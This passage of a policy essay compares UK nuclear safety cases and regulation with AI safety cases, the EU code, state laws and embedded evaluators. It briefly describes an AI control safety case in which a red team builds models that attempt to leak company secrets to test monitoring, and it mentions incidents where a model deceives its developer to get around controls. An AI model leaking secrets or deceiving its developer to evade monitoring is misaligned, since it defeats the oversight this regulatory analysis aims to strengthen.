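In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, some of them from the institute, consider a model that might try to leak a company's secrets. To test whether the company's monitoring can stop such leaks, one team builds models that attempt them. The argument holds only if the team has drawn out the models' full ability, the monitoring works as well in real use as in the test, and the extrapolation from test to real use is cautious. Nuclear inspectors face the same three questions when they assess tests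 of a cooling rig.

### Two warnings about safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and discount evidence against it. Leveson thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

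A safety case can give people confidence in an unsafe aircraft, as happened with the RAF's Nimrod. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify serious fire hazards. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case, and many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. The company left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified".

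AI developers are at least as exposed to this bias. They often design the tests, run them and decide what counts as a pass, while competitors are preparing to release similar models. A long record of use without a catastrophe could also encourage them to assume that a model is safe, as people assumed the Nimrod was.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety. ONR's recent changes have a similar aim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) tries to build opposition into the method by asking the people writing a safety case to search for "defeaters", reasons why their own argument might be wrong. The control sketch also includes opposition, since one team's job is to defeat the safeguards.

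These are good answers to the charge of bias, provided that somebody independent checks how hard the authors looked. Leveson's point about evidence is harder to answer, because British nuclear power's safety record has many possible causes and nobody can rerun its history under another system.

### Review after every change

A nuclear company has to keep its safety case up to date as the plant changes. ONR's 2026 draft also lists incidents, new research, better methods of analysis and changes near the site as reasons to update it. This principle may be the easiest to transfer, because AI models change far more often than reactors do.

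The EU code already has strong requirements for keeping reports up to date. A developer must update its report if further training, new tools or more computing power at run time materially changes what the model can do. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. A serious incident or near miss can also require an update, even if it involved a similar model from another company. Unless an exception applies, the developer's most capable models need a fresh report at least every six months, which is far more often than a nuclear plant's periodic review.

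The state laws require a new public report for a new or "substantially modified" model, but the company's own framework sets out how it decides which modifications are substantial. A developer could therefore connect a model to a powerful search tool and conclude that it had not modified the model. For the biological harm described in the previous section, that connection could matter more than a round of training.

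A company that updates its products every week could not manage a full review of every small change, so graded reviews would help. A correction to the model's tone might need only a short automated test, while new access to laboratory equipment would need a complete reassessment. The regulator should set those categories, since a developer in a hurry has an interest in calling a change small.

### How ONR treats AI in nuclear plants

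ONR has had to apply its own principles to AI. In September 2024 it published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* with the US and Canadian nuclear regulators. The three regulators advised developers to consider how much harm a failure could cause and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI that sorts maintenance records for a person to check needs less scrutiny than one that operates a valve. Because nuclear standards did not yet cover AI properly, the regulators recommended starting from established safety and security engineering.

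This approach lets designers limit how much depends on the AI by surrounding it with conventional equipment that keeps the plant safe if the AI makes a mistake. For example, an AI might recommend a reactor's power level, while a simple independent device shuts the reactor down if it gets too hot. Developers of general-purpose models seldom have this option, because a filter that has to judge the meaning of a text is usually another AI model and may share the first one's weaknesses.

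ONR also expects that companies will use AI when they write safety cases, and it does not prohibit AI in any part of the work. Under the draft, the owner of a safety case should disclose AI's influence and apply enough oversight to be sure that any AI-generated part is suitable for its purpose.

AI developers would need a stricter rule. If a company used a model to help write the safety case for that model or its successor, an error or bias in the model could affect both the product and the argument for its safety. ONR would call this a common cause failure. At the least, the developer should disclose the model's role and have people or a different system check the critical parts of the safety case.

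### What the UK method depends on

ONR's principles are mostly guidance, and they work because of the law and institutions behind them. AI regulators have only some of these.

| Condition | UK nuclear regulation | AI oversight in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that the regulator can withhold | Yes | No, though the EU can order a recall |
| A general duty to reduce risk | Yes, at every level of risk | Partly in the EU, but not in the three state laws |
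| Long records of failures | Decades for common equipment | Formal reporting has only begun |
| Agreed good practice | Detailed codes and standards | Broad agreement on procedures, less on engineering |
| Expert inspectors with access | Yes, with legal powers | Mostly auditors and evaluators whom the developer chooses |

The most important part of the UK method that AI regulators lack is the licence. New York will forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. New York's statement contains the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file one, but the law does not let it refuse a statement because a model is unsafe, as a licensing authority could.

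Signatories to the EU code decide for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable, and promise not to proceed if they aren't. They normally send the AI Office their report by the time the model goes on sale, but the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if they supply a shorter interim report. ONR, by contrast, could make the owner of Hinkley Point C wait for formal consent before installing a reactor vessel. A developer has much less reason to improve a weak safety argument once it has released the model.

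ONR's order of preference has force because companies have a legal duty to reduce risk, so a company that ignores a better safeguard may be breaking the law. ONR notes that this duty continues even where the risk is already broadly acceptable. Under the EU code, developers need only bring risks down to an acceptable level. The state laws require a company to describe its safeguards and apply them as described. Britain's general health and safety duty applies to every employer, including AI companies. But Parliament wrote it with workplaces in mind, and it is far from clear that a court would apply it to the advice a model gives a member of the public.

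Records of AI failures will take years to build. New York and Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and will publish annual summaries from 2028 and 2029. But most incidents count only if somebody has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A filter failure that injures nobody would usually go unreported. Nuclear engineers learn a great deal from such failures. The EU code at least requires developers to take near misses into account.

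AI experts do agree on some good practice. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), at least 91 per cent considered each of the proposed measures technically feasible. Between 70 and 91 per cent, depending on the type of risk, thought reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. These are ways of managing a company, though, and an engineer could not use them to decide how much data to filter or how to test the result. Only 7.9 per cent of the experts worked in industry, whereas British inspectors rely on standards that also reflect what companies have managed to do in practice.

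### Evaluators inside the companies

Illinois's auditors will have stronger rights than most outsiders have had. The developer must show them unredacted documents and any other material they reasonably need, but may require them to read it on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

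But the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the law, so a company could pass by following a poor framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls", a term the Act does not define. An auditor could read the term broadly enough to examine whether the safeguards work, or could limit the assessment to job descriptions and reporting lines.

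The closest current substitute for a nuclear inspector is an outside evaluator who works inside the AI company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

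Such evaluators can see what no published framework would reveal, such as a failed test the company left out or a disagreement among its staff. They can also follow a model while the developer is still building it, when changes are easy to make. ONR wants its inspectors involved early for the same reason.

Evaluators are in a much weaker position than inspectors because they work at the company only with its agreement. They cannot stop a release, and their criticism doesn't have a regulator's authority behind it, as a bank examiner's does. They may also hesitate to publish a damaging report for fear of losing access, even if the company never threatens to withdraw it.

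A regulator could remove some of these weaknesses without hiring hundreds of experts. It could appoint the evaluators itself, charge developers for the evaluations and receive unredacted reports. New York's law already makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them, much as nuclear companies pay for ONR. Evaluators appointed this way would have the independence and legal access of an inspector, but the regulator would still need the power to act on what they found.
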